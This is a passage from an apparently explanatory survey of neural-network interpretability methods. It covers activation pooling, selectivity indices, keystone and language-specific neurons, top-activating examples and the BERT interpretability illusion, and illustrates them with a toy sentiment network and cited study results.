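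The maximum gave the best results on two of the three topics, and the last position was best on environmental sentences by a very small margin. In the model with the best environmental result, the last position gave 95.1 per cent accuracy and the maximum 95.0. Each rule was more accurate in two of the four models, never by more than 0.4 points. The advantage of the maximum on social sentences looks more real, since it beat the last position in all four models, by 0.7 to 1.9 points. Hazenoot and colleagues suggest that the environmental task is easy enough for the last token to contain all the information the probe needs, while the harder topics depend on a few strong signals elsewhere in the sentence.

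The mean was not the best rule in any of these comparisons, but it was the best guide to *how much* of a text concerned a topic. Hazenoot and colleagues built ten-sentence paragraphs with zero to ten sentences about the topic, and checked whether the probe's score rose with that number. The rank correlation was between 0.82 and 0.93 with mean pooling, and between 0.61 and 0.89 with whichever rule had been most accurate at detecting the topic in single sentences. This makes sense because a second relevant sentence raises the mean but may not change the maximum.

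Last-position readings were also more sensitive to the wording of the prompt. The prompt containing each sentence usually asked the model whether the topic was present, so the last token was part of the question. When Hazenoot and colleagues tried seven wordings on the governance task, accuracy varied by 3.2 to 4.8 points with the last position, depending on the model, and by 0.6 to 2.4 points with the mean. A unit that looks important at the last position may therefore be activated partly by the wording of the question.

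Swift and Psounis (2026), in *Follow the Features*, wanted to pick 100 good training examples out of a large dataset by choosing those that most strongly expressed a few prominent SAE features. This required one value per feature for each example. The last token's activation is a reasonable choice because it is the only one computed from the whole example, but the mean is also reasonable because a model learns from every token during training. They fixed the sequence length at 256 tokens so that no selection method could gain an advantage simply by choosing longer examples.

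A model trained on examples selected using the last position scored 4.18 on a combined measure of performance, compared with 3.68 for the mean and 2.77 for random selection. Most of the gap between the last position and the mean came from a difference of 0.28 percentage points in how often a judge preferred the model's answers, on a test of 300 questions. That is less than one question, so the result is very weak evidence for preferring the last position. Both rules beat random selection, which suggests that the choice of rule mattered less here than using the features at all.

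One can also learn the weights from data. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, trained a small scoring function to weight each position, then took the weighted average. When they used this to detect toxic messages from the activations of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) rose from 73.5 with fixed pooling to 80.5. A more elaborate version reached 84.5. They used the same mechanism to combine layers as well as positions, so the improvement is not all due to better pooling over tokens. Learned weights also make the summary harder to interpret, because it now depends on the labels used to train them, and a high value may reflect the scoring function as much as the unit.

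### Checking which token is being read

A poor choice of position can make the results look better. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou (2026) showed a vision-language model photographs of scenes and asked it to choose one of four emotional categories: happiness, sadness, fear or threat, and neutral. Zhou then trained a classifier at each layer to predict a photograph's category from the model's activations. Guessing among four categories gives a balanced accuracy (the accuracy averaged over the categories) of 0.250.

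When Zhou read the activations at the first token of the model's answer, the classifier already scored 0.661 at layer 0. That is suspicious, because the model has done no processing at layer 0 and the vector at each position encodes only the token there. The classifier could learn that a word for fear goes with the label "fear" without any information from the photograph. The model had already run through all its layers to produce that word, so the score at layer 0 reflected that earlier processing.

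At the last token of the prompt, accuracy at layer 0 was exactly 0.250. Every photograph came with the same prompt, so the vector at this position was identical for all of them at layer 0, and the classifier could only guess. If accuracy at this position rises in later layers, the model must have moved information there from the photograph.

Zhou used the last prompt token throughout the main analyses, because mixing positions within one ranking of neurons would make differences between neurons indistinguishable from differences between positions. The layer-0 test takes little compute and also works for other pooling rules, though it needs a little more care with them. A mean over the tokens of a film review will probably predict the verdict at layer 0, because the average still reflects which words the review contains. A good score in a later layer therefore doesn't prove that the model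 has worked anything out, even though the answer hasn't leaked.

### Padding and massive activations

Pooling should exclude padding tokens. To process several texts at once, software usually adds these meaningless tokens to the shorter texts until all have the same length, and the record then includes activations at the padding. Suppose a unit averages 3 over a 100-token text padded to 400 tokens. If its activations at the padding are 0, the mean falls to 0.75. Padding can also change the maximum. When a unit's highest activation on the text is −0.5, a single 0 at a padding token raises the maximum to 0. If the padding comes at the end, last-position pooling returns the activation at a padding token instead of one from the text.

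The remedy is to pool only over non-padding positions, as Meyoyan and Del Corro do. In their formulas, the sum and the maximum run over these positions, and n is the number of them. For pooling with learned weights, they set the score of each padding position to minus infinity, so its weight is zero.

A less obvious problem is *massive activations*, which Mingjie Sun and colleagues described in 2024. These are extremely large values in a few coordinates of the residual stream at a few tokens, most often the first. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026), they are often several orders of magnitude larger than normal values. The affected coordinates rise together in nearly fixed proportions, and the resulting vectors are almost constant. The model in effect uses these vectors as extra weights, so they contain very little information about the particular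 text.

A very large value at the first token can distort both mean and max pooling. Suppose a coordinate is 1,000 at the first token and 1 at every other token. Its mean is about 11 over 100 tokens and about 2 over 1,000 tokens, so differences in the mean between texts mostly reflect their length. Its maximum is 1,000 for every text, so it doesn't distinguish between them. If the first token is excluded, the mean and maximum are both 1.

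Massive activations occur in only some layers. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that one or two early blocks add the large values to the residual stream, where they persist through the middle layers until late blocks cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, they appear in the second of 32 layers and disappear in the 31st. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also found that they emerge abruptly within a single layer. The problem is worst in the middle layers, where researchers often take their readings.

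Sun, Canziani and colleagues also traced the values mainly to the MLP. In the neurons responsible, the two sets of input weights point in almost the same direction, so *gate* and *in* rise together and their product grows roughly with the square of the input's match to that direction. Unusually large output weights then magnify this product. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a simpler trigger, in which the values appear once a single coordinate of the MLP's input passes a threshold.

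Dropping the first token is a sensible default, but it may not be enough, because other tokens with little meaning can also have massive activations. It is safer to measure the length of the residual stream vector at every position, and to exclude or separately report any position where it is hundreds of times the typical value. This exclusion applies only to the summary. Removing the massive activations from the network itself would be a different experiment, because the model's output may depend on them.

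## Averaging activations and counting how often units fire

Pooling leaves one number per unit for each input. The next step is to collapse the inputs as well, so that each unit has a single number for the whole dataset. For a unit with values a₁, …, a_N on N inputs, four common summaries are

mean = (a₁ + … + a_N) / N

absolute mean = (|a₁| + … + |a_N|) / N

firing frequency = (number of inputs on which a is above a threshold, usually 0) / N

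class selectivity = (μ_in − μ_out) / (μ_in + μ_out)

where μ_in is the unit's mean over the inputs in one category and μ_out is its mean over all the others. If activations are never negative, class selectivity runs from −1 to 1. It is 0 when the two means are equal and 1 when the unit is silent outside the category. One can also skip pooling and treat every token as a separate case, as the studies of language neurons below do.

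Here are the results for the toy network. No activation in it is negative, so the mean and the absolute mean are the same.

| Unit | Mean | Firing frequency | Mean on positive reviews | Mean on negative reviews | Class selectivity | What the unit does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | adds a constant |
| D | 3 | 100% | 5 | 1 | 0.67 (positive) | nothing |
| C | 2.4 | 60% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 | affects nine of the ten answers |
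| B | 0.8 | 10% | 0 | 1.6 | 1 (negative) | decides the answer on N5 |

Switching C between 0 and 4 would change the answer on every review except N5, yet none of the summaries ranks C first. The mean and the firing frequency both rank A and D above C. C's class selectivity is zero because "good" appears in three positive reviews and three negative ones.

B gets a perfect selectivity score of 1, although it fires on only one of the five negative reviews. Someone who took the score to mean that B detects negative reviews would be wrong about the other four.

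### What an average hides

B's mean of 0.8 is also the mean of a unit that outputs 0.8 on every review. For a unit that is never negative,

mean = firing frequency × mean when firing

which for B is 0.1 × 8. The mean alone doesn't reveal which factor is small. If only one review in a thousand were sarcastic, B's mean would fall to 0.008, but B would still decide the answer on every sarcastic review. Reporting the firing frequency next to the mean solves this particular problem.

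C's activation is always 0 or 4, so it never equals its mean of 2.4. This can matter in later experiments, because mean ablation of C would feed 2.4 to the rest of the network.

A gated neuron's positive and negative activations can also cancel in the mean. A neuron at 5.72 on half the inputs and −5.72 on the other half has a mean of 0, although it strongly affects the residual stream every time. Its absolute mean, 5.72, better reflects the size of its activations. But a neuron that stays at 5.72 on every input has the same absolute mean, even though it always changes the residual stream in the same direction. Averaging positive and negative activations separately avoids both problems.

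Negative values can also make the selectivity formula meaningless. If a neuron's mean activation is 2 inside a category and −1.9 outside it, the formula gives 3.9 / 0.1 = 39, although the maximum is supposed to be 1.

The standard deviation is also easy to add. In the toy network it is 0 for A, 2.4 for B, 1.96 for C and 2 for D, so it shows that A is constant. It doesn't help with D, which varies about as much as C but has no effect on the score.

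### Class selectivity in image networks

Morcos and colleagues used the class selectivity index on image networks in 2018. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared it with several other measures on the same units. They ran about 1.3 million photographs from 1,000 categories through AlexNet, an influential early image classifier, and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They then recorded 5,210 units from its last three hidden layers and calculated each unit's index for the category with the highest mean activation.

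Unit fc7.31 had the highest score of any hidden unit, 0.94, but only 11 per cent of the 100 images that activated it most strongly came from the category in question.

Both figures can be true at once. A score of 0.94 means that the unit's mean inside the category is about 32 times its mean outside. Suppose the unit outputs roughly 16 on every image in the category. Outside it, suppose the unit outputs 50 on 1 per cent of images and 0 on the rest, for a mean of 0.5. The index is then (16 − 0.5) / (16 + 0.5) = 0.94. But 1 per cent of 720,000 images is 7,200, and all of these activate the unit more strongly than anything in the category does. (The activations here are made up, but the number of images is close to the real one.)

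The cause is the large number of zeros. Another AlexNet unit that Gale and colleagues examined had an activation of exactly 0 on 596,734 images, about 83 per cent of the total. With so many zeros, μ_out is small for almost any category, so the index is close to 1. In the layer that contains fc7.31, 1,487 of the 2,239 recorded units scored above 0.9. When Gale and colleagues instead measured the share of the 60 images that activated a unit most strongly that came from a single category, only 14 units in that layer scored above 0.9.

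A unit can have a high index for more than one category. One unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common category among the images that activated it most strongly was orangutans, at 14 per cent. Across that layer, units averaged 0.848 for their best category and 0.831 for their second best.

Gale and colleagues also constructed extreme cases. A unit that responds to only one image gets a score of 1 for that image's category. A unit that is highly active on every category, but slightly more active on one, can score only 0.06 even though the images that activate it most all come from that one category.

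The same thing happened in a later network, VGG-16, with units that other researchers had labelled as bus detectors. Gale and colleagues tested them on 100,000 images, of which 300 showed buses. These are two of the units:

| | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Mean activation on buses | 157.6 | 54.0 |
| Mean activation on other images | 15.2 | 5.9 |
| Class selectivity | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Share of buses on which it fires | 99% | 94% |
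| Share of other images on which it fires | 49% | 22% |
| Buses among its 100 strongest images | 53% | 8% |

The two units have nearly the same index value, but buses make up more than half of the images that activate the first unit most strongly and less than a tenth of those for the second. Firing frequency doesn't explain this difference either, since the second unit fires less often than the first on images without buses.

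Gale and colleagues concluded that the hidden layers of these networks contain no object detectors, but this depends on how strictly "object detector" is defined. Their best-known example is an AlexNet unit that responds to monarch butterflies, which appeared in 59 of the 60 images that activated it most strongly. They point out that more than 99 per cent of the images above the unit's best detection threshold were not monarchs. This is partly because only about one image in 580 was a monarch. Even a unit that fired on every monarch and on 2 per cent of other images would have about 14,400 false alarms against 1,241 correct detections. A better reason for doubt is that the unit's activation was zero on 72 of the monarchs, and that the 59 in its top 60 were only 5 per cent of all the monarchs in the set.

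The problem with the index is arithmetical and would arise in any network whose units are usually inactive, not just in AlexNet, which is now mainly of historical interest. Sparse autoencoder features are inactive on most inputs by design, so using the index on them requires particular care.

### Units that are highly active on everything

Averages can still find units that matter a great deal. In May 2026, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, used them to look for what they call *keystone neurons*. They count as a neuron any single output of a learned matrix in the model, including the matrices in the attention blocks, and they record it before any non-linear function. Their procedure had four steps:

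1. Give the model four prompts, one each for general knowledge, mathematics, coding and multilingual ability, and let it write a full response to each.
2. For each prompt, average the absolute activation of every neuron over the generated tokens.
3. Within each block of the model, keep the neurons with the highest averages on that prompt, and then keep only those that made the list for all four prompts.
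4. Rank the survivors, set a small share from the top of the ranking to zero, and test the model. Repeat with different shares.

The intersection in step 3 removes neurons that are very active on only one kind of task, leaving a small group with high activations on every kind. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the final set had 90 neurons, or 0.0072 per cent of the total.

Setting those 90 neurons to zero reduced the model's score to 0 on all four benchmarks. Its original score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was 0.713, and zeroing 90 random neurons lowered it only to 0.706. The other models in the main comparison also fell to 0 on every benchmark. Zeroing random neurons usually had little effect, though it cut Qwen3-8B's mathematics score from 0.942 to 0.638.

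A score of exactly 0 on MMLU is well below the 0.25 or so expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that the models had stopped producing answers the test could mark. They may still have had the knowledge. Results for Qwen3-8B support this explanation. Its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better) on ordinary web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5, compared with 17.2 after random masking. But perplexity in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 11.8 to 522, so that model had lost the ability to predict text.

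Ji and colleagues were looking for neurons whose removal does serious damage, so collapse is also partly built into the definition. It is surprising that so few neurons can cause it and that four prompts are enough to find them. When they repeated the search with five separate groups of prompts, the sets of neurons overlapped by 74 to 97 per cent on average, depending on the model.

Unit A in the toy network has the highest activation on every review, which is the profile this method selects for. Zeroing A would lower every score by 5 and turn all five positive reviews negative, but replacing it with its average would change nothing, because A is constant. If keystone neurons were also constant, replacing them with their averages should be harmless too. Ji and colleagues tried this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using each neuron's average over a response, and all four scores again fell to 0.

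This is a little puzzling, because the keystone neurons vary little relative to how active they are. The explanation may be that a small percentage change in a very active neuron is still large compared with other neurons' activations. A neuron that is usually at 100 and varies by 3 per cent moves by about 3, which could be more than another neuron's entire activation. So these neurons can be identified by their high average, but the model seems to depend on the variation that averaging removes.

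### Comparing two averages

Subtracting one average from another removes constants like A. Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, did this with language models specialised for mathematics or code. They took 800 prompts from the model's own task and 800 from each of two unrelated tasks, question answering and everyday dialogue. For each neuron, they averaged the absolute activation over the tokens of each prompt and calculated

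S = (mean on target prompts − mean on unrelated prompts) / standard deviation over all prompts

They then permanently removed neurons from the model. Removing the 35 per cent with the lowest scores cut the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from 94.5 to 57.9 per cent. Removing low-scoring neurons did less harm than removing the same number at random. Removing about 10 per cent with the highest scores reduced accuracy on the target task to zero, while performance on the unrelated tasks stayed fairly stable.

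This is good evidence that a difference between averages can carry information about what a model needs. The contrast between target and unrelated tasks is harder to interpret, because the researchers scored them differently. Mathematics answers had to match exactly, whereas outputs on the unrelated tasks were scored on how similar in meaning they were to the original model's, which is a more forgiving measure.

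Siam and colleagues also explain that the subtraction loses information about how active a neuron is on the target task. A neuron that averages 0.5 on the target task and 0.8 elsewhere has the same difference as one that averages 0.1 and 0.4, so the two can get the same score. But the first is five times as active on the target task, and removing it may do more harm. They think the build-up of such losses is one reason accuracy falls faster as more neurons are removed.

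The formula also fails on the toy network, because standardising a difference doesn't make it a measure of reliance. If positive reviews are the target, D ranks first with a score of (5 − 1) / 2 = 2, although it does nothing, and C scores 0.

### An entropy score for language neurons

Firing frequency has had its most thorough trial in the search for *language neurons*, which fire mainly on text in one language. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, fed several models 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of up to seven languages. For every neuron, they recorded the share of tokens in each language on which it fired, p₁ to p_L, and calculated the *language activation probability entropy*, or LAPE:

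p′_k = p_k / (p₁ + … + p_L)

LAPE = −(p′₁ ln p′₁ + … + p′_L ln p′_L)

The first line turns the firing rates into shares that add up to 1. The second computes the entropy of those shares, which is low when one or two languages account for most of the total and highest when all languages have equal shares. With three languages, the maximum is ln 3, or 1.10 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms).

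If a neuron fires on 60 per cent of French tokens and 5 per cent each of English and Chinese tokens, its rates add up to 70 per cent. Dividing each rate by this total gives shares of 0.857, 0.071 and 0.071. The entropy of these shares is 0.132 + 0.188 + 0.188, or about 0.51. The table compares this neuron with three others.

| Firing rate on French, English, Chinese | LAPE | Highest rate above 51.5%? |
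|---|---|---|
| 60%, 5%, 5% | 0.51 | yes |
| 6%, 0.5%, 0.5% | 0.51 | no |
| 40%, 0%, 0% | 0 | no |
| 60%, 55%, 55% | 1.10 | yes |

The first two neurons have the same score because dividing by the total removes information about how often a neuron fires overall. Without another rule, the list would fill with neurons that hardly ever fire. Tang and colleagues therefore take the 1 per cent of neurons with the lowest entropy and also require a minimum firing rate in at least one language. They set this minimum at the 95th percentile of all firing rates in the model, which was 51.5 per cent in the largest version of LLaMA-2. Of these two neurons, only the first meets the minimum.

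With this minimum, the method can only find neurons that fire on more than half of the tokens in at least one language. The third neuron fires only on French tokens, but the filter rejects it because it fires on just 40 per cent of them. The filter would also reject Unit B and a neuron that fired only on one common French verb.

Counting also ignores how strongly a unit fires. Unit D's activation is 5 on positive reviews and 1 on negative ones, but it fires on all of them, so its entropy across the two categories is the highest possible. With a threshold of 2 instead of 0, it would count as firing only on positive reviews and look perfectly specific to them.

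In gated models, Tang and colleagues count a neuron as firing when the gate, after its non-linear function, is above zero. They ignore the other factor, *in*, so the score shows when the gate is open but not whether the neuron adds or subtracts its output vector. For example, a neuron with a gate of 3 and an *in* value of −2 counts as firing, although it strongly subtracts that vector.

Even so, firing frequency seems to work better than mean activation for identifying language-specific neurons. Tang and colleagues tried a variant of their entropy formula that used each neuron's mean activation in each language instead of its firing frequency. They then set the selected neurons in a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model to zero and measured perplexity in each language. Zeroing the neurons chosen by frequency raised perplexity mostly in the intended language. Zeroing those chosen by mean activation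 affected other languages more. For example, zeroing the Indonesian set also raised perplexity in Spanish.

### How the score depends on the languages compared

A neuron's entropy depends on which languages are compared. Suppose that the first neuron in the table also fires on 60 per cent of Spanish tokens. Without Spanish in the comparison, its entropy is 0.51 out of a possible 1.10, and it looks specific to French. Adding Spanish raises the entropy to 0.96 out of a possible 1.39, so the same neuron is much less likely to make the list. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the method is relative in this way and that there is no absolute threshold for a single language.

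Real languages overlap enough for this to matter. *Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 21 languages in Llama-3.1-8B and found that Swedish and Danish shared 290 neurons, about three quarters of each language's set. Such neurons stay on the list because entropy is low whenever a few languages dominate. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) notes that the method therefore counts a neuron shared by several languages as specific to them if its score is low enough. A neuron labelled Swedish can therefore be one that responds to Scandinavian languages in general, and a comparison without Danish or Norwegian would not reveal this.

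The label can also be wrong about the kind of thing the neuron detects. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) rewrote sentences from Hindi and other languages in Latin letters and repeated the search. Neurons that respond to Hindi as a language should appear in both searches. But for languages that don't normally use the Latin alphabet, the units found in both searches usually made up less than 30 per cent of those found in either. The sets for romanised text also shared almost no units with the English sets.

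Shuffling the words in each sentence, which destroys the grammar but keeps the script, had much less effect. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Korean, the overlap between the original and shuffled sets was often above 70 per cent. So a "Hindi neuron" is probably closer to a detector of Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi. Verma and colleagues checked whether the separation arose because the models couldn't understand romanised text, but the larger models could translate it fairly well and showed the same separation.

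Selectivity scores generally can't separate properties that nearly always occur together in ordinary data, such as Hindi and Devanagari. Counting how often a unit fires on such data won't show which of the two it responds to. To find out, the researcher has to construct inputs in which one changes and the other doesn't.

### Does changing language neurons change the language?

There is plenty of evidence that these neurons can influence the language a model writes in. When asked questions in Indonesian, the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model answered in Indonesian only 40 per cent of the time. This rose to 99 per cent when Tang and colleagues raised the activations of the Indonesian neurons to their average on Indonesian text. For Vietnamese, it rose from 60 to 97 per cent. Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024) likewise found that altering a few language-specific neurons drastically changed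 how often the target language appeared in a model's output.

In a harder test, Gurgurov and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B six simple questions, such as "What is your name?", in one language and tried to make it answer in another without mentioning the second language in the prompt. Adding each target-language neuron's average activation to its current value worked in 43.3 per cent of cases. Also silencing the neurons for the question's language raised this to 55.4 per cent. These figures are for their largest sets of neurons, and success was more common for languages that are probably well represented in the training data. Six simple questions are a narrow test, but the interventions did change the language of the output.

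In *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025) set language neurons in three small models to high or typical values for the target language. They report success in about 90 per cent of cases, far more than 55.4 per cent, but their measure is much easier to satisfy. An intervention succeeds if it makes the answer in the target language more probable relative to the same answer in the source language. A change from one in a million to two in a million would count if the probability of the source-language answer stayed the same. The result shows that the intervention reliably shifts the probabilities in the expected direction, but it doesn't show that the model would answer in the target language.

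The same interventions did little to improve the models' abilities. When Rahmanisa and colleagues amplified the neurons for a test's language, average accuracy changed by between −0.8 and +1.3 percentage points, depending on the model and the test. Amplifying the neurons for another language usually lowered it, by up to 7.2 points. One would expect this if the neurons mainly affect the choice of language and have little to do with the knowledge needed for the answer.

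The evidence conflicts on whether a model depends on these neurons. Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, used LAPE to select English neurons in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 base model and set them to zero. The model's score on MMLU, an English exam, barely changed, going from 0.4579 to 0.4576. Zeroing the same number of random neurons reduced it to 0.4249, so by this test the neurons LAPE selected as English mattered less for the exam than random ones.

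One reason may be that LAPE is designed to leave out neurons that fire on every language. The fourth neuron in the earlier table fires on 60 per cent of French tokens and 55 per cent of English and Chinese ones, so its entropy is almost the maximum. If a model uses neurons like this to handle facts or grammar in all its languages, a random set will include some of them, unlike the LAPE set.

English is probably the worst case. Tang and colleagues found only 836 English neurons in the largest LLaMA-2 model, compared with roughly 5,000 to 6,000 for each of the other six languages. They suggest that English needs fewer dedicated neurons because it dominates the training data. Another possibility is that the neurons English depends on also fire on other languages and so never get a low score.

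MMLU is also a poor test of language neurons, since the model only has to choose among four options. If the neurons control the language of the output, silencing them should do more harm when the model has to write. Le and Li also tested this, using GPT-4o to score answers to open-ended questions on a scale of 1 to 10. Tang and colleagues had run a similar test on the 70-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 as the judge. The table shows the scores in each language before and after silencing the neurons for that language.

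| Language | LAPE neurons, 70B model (Tang and colleagues) | LAPE neurons, 7B model (Le and Li) | Random neurons, 7B model | CRANE neurons, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | not reported | 3.23 → 3.04 | 3.23 → 2.10 | 3.23 → 1.64 |
| Chinese | 4.30 → 2.46 | 2.37 → 2.67 | 2.37 → 2.16 | 2.37 → 1.47 |
| Vietnamese | 3.70 → 2.74 | 1.93 → 2.26 | 1.93 → 1.86 | 1.93 → 1.71 |

For English, the open-ended results agree with those from MMLU. Silencing the LAPE neurons had a small effect, while silencing random ones did considerably more damage. For Chinese and Vietnamese, Tang and colleagues found large drops in scores, while Le and Li found slight increases.

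Several differences between the studies could account for this. Le and Li used a smaller model and compared three languages instead of seven, which changes the entropy of every neuron. Their base model also wrote so badly that its scores were already near the bottom of the scale and could not fall much further. Low starting scores can't be the whole explanation, because they also silenced the same neurons in the chat version of the model, which scored 6.8 in Chinese and 7.0 in Vietnamese before silencing. Its Chinese score fell by only 0.1, and its Vietnamese score rose to 7.3.

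The choice of zero may matter as well. Rahmanisa and colleagues found that, when the source language was Indonesian, setting the *English* neurons to zero made English answers relatively more likely in 84 to 100 per cent of cases, the opposite of what silencing should do. In these models, a neuron whose gate is closed often has a slightly negative value, so setting it to zero can raise it. When they instead set each neuron to a low value from its own range (its 10th percentile), English answers became relatively more likely in 5 to 34 per cent of cases. Some experiments that seem to switch language neurons off may therefore be slightly raising their values.

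Le and Li's own method, CRANE, scores neurons by tracing the model's output score backwards through the layers, instead of by firing rate, and gives each neuron a share of the credit on each input. It then selects neurons whose credit is unusually concentrated in a few inputs of the target language, compared with other neurons in the same layer. Silencing these neurons reduced performance in the target language more than silencing neurons chosen by LAPE or at random, on both the open-ended questions and the multiple-choice tests, except on the Chinese exam, where silencing random neurons did slightly more damage. But on the English exam, silencing CRANE's Vietnamese set was almost as harmful as silencing its English set (the scores were 0.352 and 0.348).

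That last result suggests that the neurons CRANE finds matter, but not only for a single language. In the chat model, silencing its English set cut the English score from 8.0 to 5.9 and the Vietnamese score from 7.0 to 3.2. Silencing its Vietnamese set cut the Vietnamese score less, to 4.9.

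## Finding the inputs that activate a unit most

An average makes Unit B hard to find, because B fires so rarely. But its maximum is 8, and a researcher who read the review behind that maximum would probably notice the sarcasm. Many studies therefore rely on *top-activating examples*, the inputs in a dataset on which a unit's activation is highest. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Run the network on a large dataset and keep, for each unit, the ten or twenty inputs with the highest activations. For texts, this usually means the highest activation at any token.
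2. Mark the tokens on which the unit was most active.
3. Ask a person or a language model what the examples have in common, and write a short description.
4. Give the description to a second person or model, who uses it to predict the unit's activations on new inputs.
5. Score the description by comparing the predictions with the real activations.

In the toy network, the first three steps would give something like this:

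| Unit | Maximum | Reviews at the maximum | Likely description | What the unit does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | all ten | film reviews | adds a constant |
| B | 8 | N5 | sarcasm | decides the answer on N5 |
| D | 5 | P1 to P5 | positive reviews | nothing |
| C | 4 | P1, N2, P3, N4, P5, N5 | the word "good" | affects nine of the ten answers |

B ranked last by mean and now ranks second. C, which the network uses most, ranks last because its activations happen to be small. The examples are more useful than the ranking here, since the descriptions of B and C are both right about what makes them fire.

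D's description would also get a perfect score in step 5, even though D has no effect on the network's output, because the score only compares the description with the unit's activations.

A unit's maximum also depends on whether the dataset contains inputs that strongly activate it. Without N5, B's maximum would be 0 and B would look dead. For gated neurons, one should keep the lowest activations as well as the highest.

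### Writing and scoring descriptions

In 2023, a team at OpenAI automated the last three steps. The team gave a language model some text with a neuron's activation at each token and asked for a short explanation of what the neuron fires on (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024, *Automated Interpretability*). A model then used the explanation to guess the activations on other text, and the explanation's score was the correlation between the guessed and real activations. For example, if the real activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 2 and the guesses are 0, 1, 9 and 0, the correlation is 0.95.

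The team applied this to GPT-2, an early language model. According to the survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), the explanations reached a correlation of at least 0.8 for more than 1,000 neurons but failed to capture the behaviour of the vast majority.

Guessing an activation for every token is expensive, so later work mostly uses yes-or-no questions. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source pipeline that can ask these questions in two ways. In *detection*, a model reads the description and picks out the texts that it thinks activate the unit. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in the texts are marked, and the model judges whether those tokens activate the unit. EleutherAI estimated that describing 1.5 million learned features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about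 $200,000 using earlier methods.

These scores can make a description sound more accurate than it would be on ordinary text. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical test, with 50 texts that activate the feature and 50 that don't. Suppose a judge using the description classifies 90 per cent of each group correctly, and the feature activates on one text in a thousand. In 100,000 ordinary texts, the judge would correctly flag 90 of the 100 that activate the feature, but would also flag 9,990 that don't. Fewer than one in a hundred of the flagged texts would activate the feature.

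A high-scoring description doesn't guarantee that a neuron has a single meaning. *DUNE* (2026) describes three neurons in a small Gemma model that respond to several kinds of text. One responds to both web styling and conversational prose, and its description scores 0.64. Another responds to mathematical notation and everyday prose, yet its description scores 0.93.

One remedy is to write several descriptions per neuron. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) had a language model list everything a neuron's top examples might have in common. They split the list into single conditions and grouped similar ones. They then repeatedly checked each group's description against activations on held-out text and revised it, which raised the scores by about 0.05 to 0.10. Neurons in Llama-3.1-8B had about five groups each, and those in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B had a little over two.

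The groups come from a model's written guesses, so these numbers are not a reliable count of the neuron's meanings. The first prompt encourages the model to include every plausible cue, and a wordier model could produce more groups from the same neuron. The final scores were also modest, between 0.39 and 0.66.

### The BERT illusion

Even when a unit's top examples share an obvious theme, its top examples from another dataset may not show that theme. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found this in BERT, an early transformer from Google (*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, 2021). BERT adds a special token to the start of each text, and its final vector at that token often serves as a summary of the sentence. The researchers treated each of the vector's 768 coordinates as a neuron.

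They recorded these neurons on 624,712 sentences from four datasets. The table shows what they found for neuron 221 in three of them.

| Dataset | Sentences | Theme of neuron 221's top sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 | historical events, with a date at the start |
| Online novels | 198,085 | a character taking out an object |

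The fourth dataset was a random sample of 203,736 Wikipedia sentences. Someone who had used only the Quora questions could reasonably have concluded that this neuron responds to song titles.

To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed people sets of ten sentences and asked whether each set had a pattern. Each set contained the top ten sentences for a neuron, the top ten for a *random direction* (an arbitrary weighted mixture of all 768 neurons), or ten sentences chosen at random. Two people judged each set. They knew which dataset it came from, but not whether the sentences were top-activating or random.

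| Source of the ten sentences | Number judged | Both people found a pattern | They disagreed | Average sentences fitting a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.89 |
| Random selection | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.05 |

People rarely agreed on a pattern in a random selection of sentences, so they weren't simply imagining the patterns. But random directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did, so a clear theme in ten sentences is poor evidence that the network uses a particular neuron to represent that theme. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

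Bolukbasi and colleagues give a mostly geometrical explanation. BERT places sentences with similar meanings close together, and the four datasets occupy largely separate regions of the space. Ranking each dataset's sentences by a neuron's activation is like looking for the easternmost villages in each of several countries. Neighbouring villages tend to have similar industries, so the easternmost might all be fishing villages in one country and mining villages in another. Similarly, a neuron's top sentences in one dataset can share a meaning without the neuron representing that meaning.

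They distinguish three ways in which the space could represent a concept:

- A *local* concept is a cluster of similar sentences, with no direction along which the concept becomes steadily more common.
- A *global* concept has such a direction, and it works from any starting point in the space.
- A *dataset-level* concept has a direction that works only in the region where one dataset's sentences lie.

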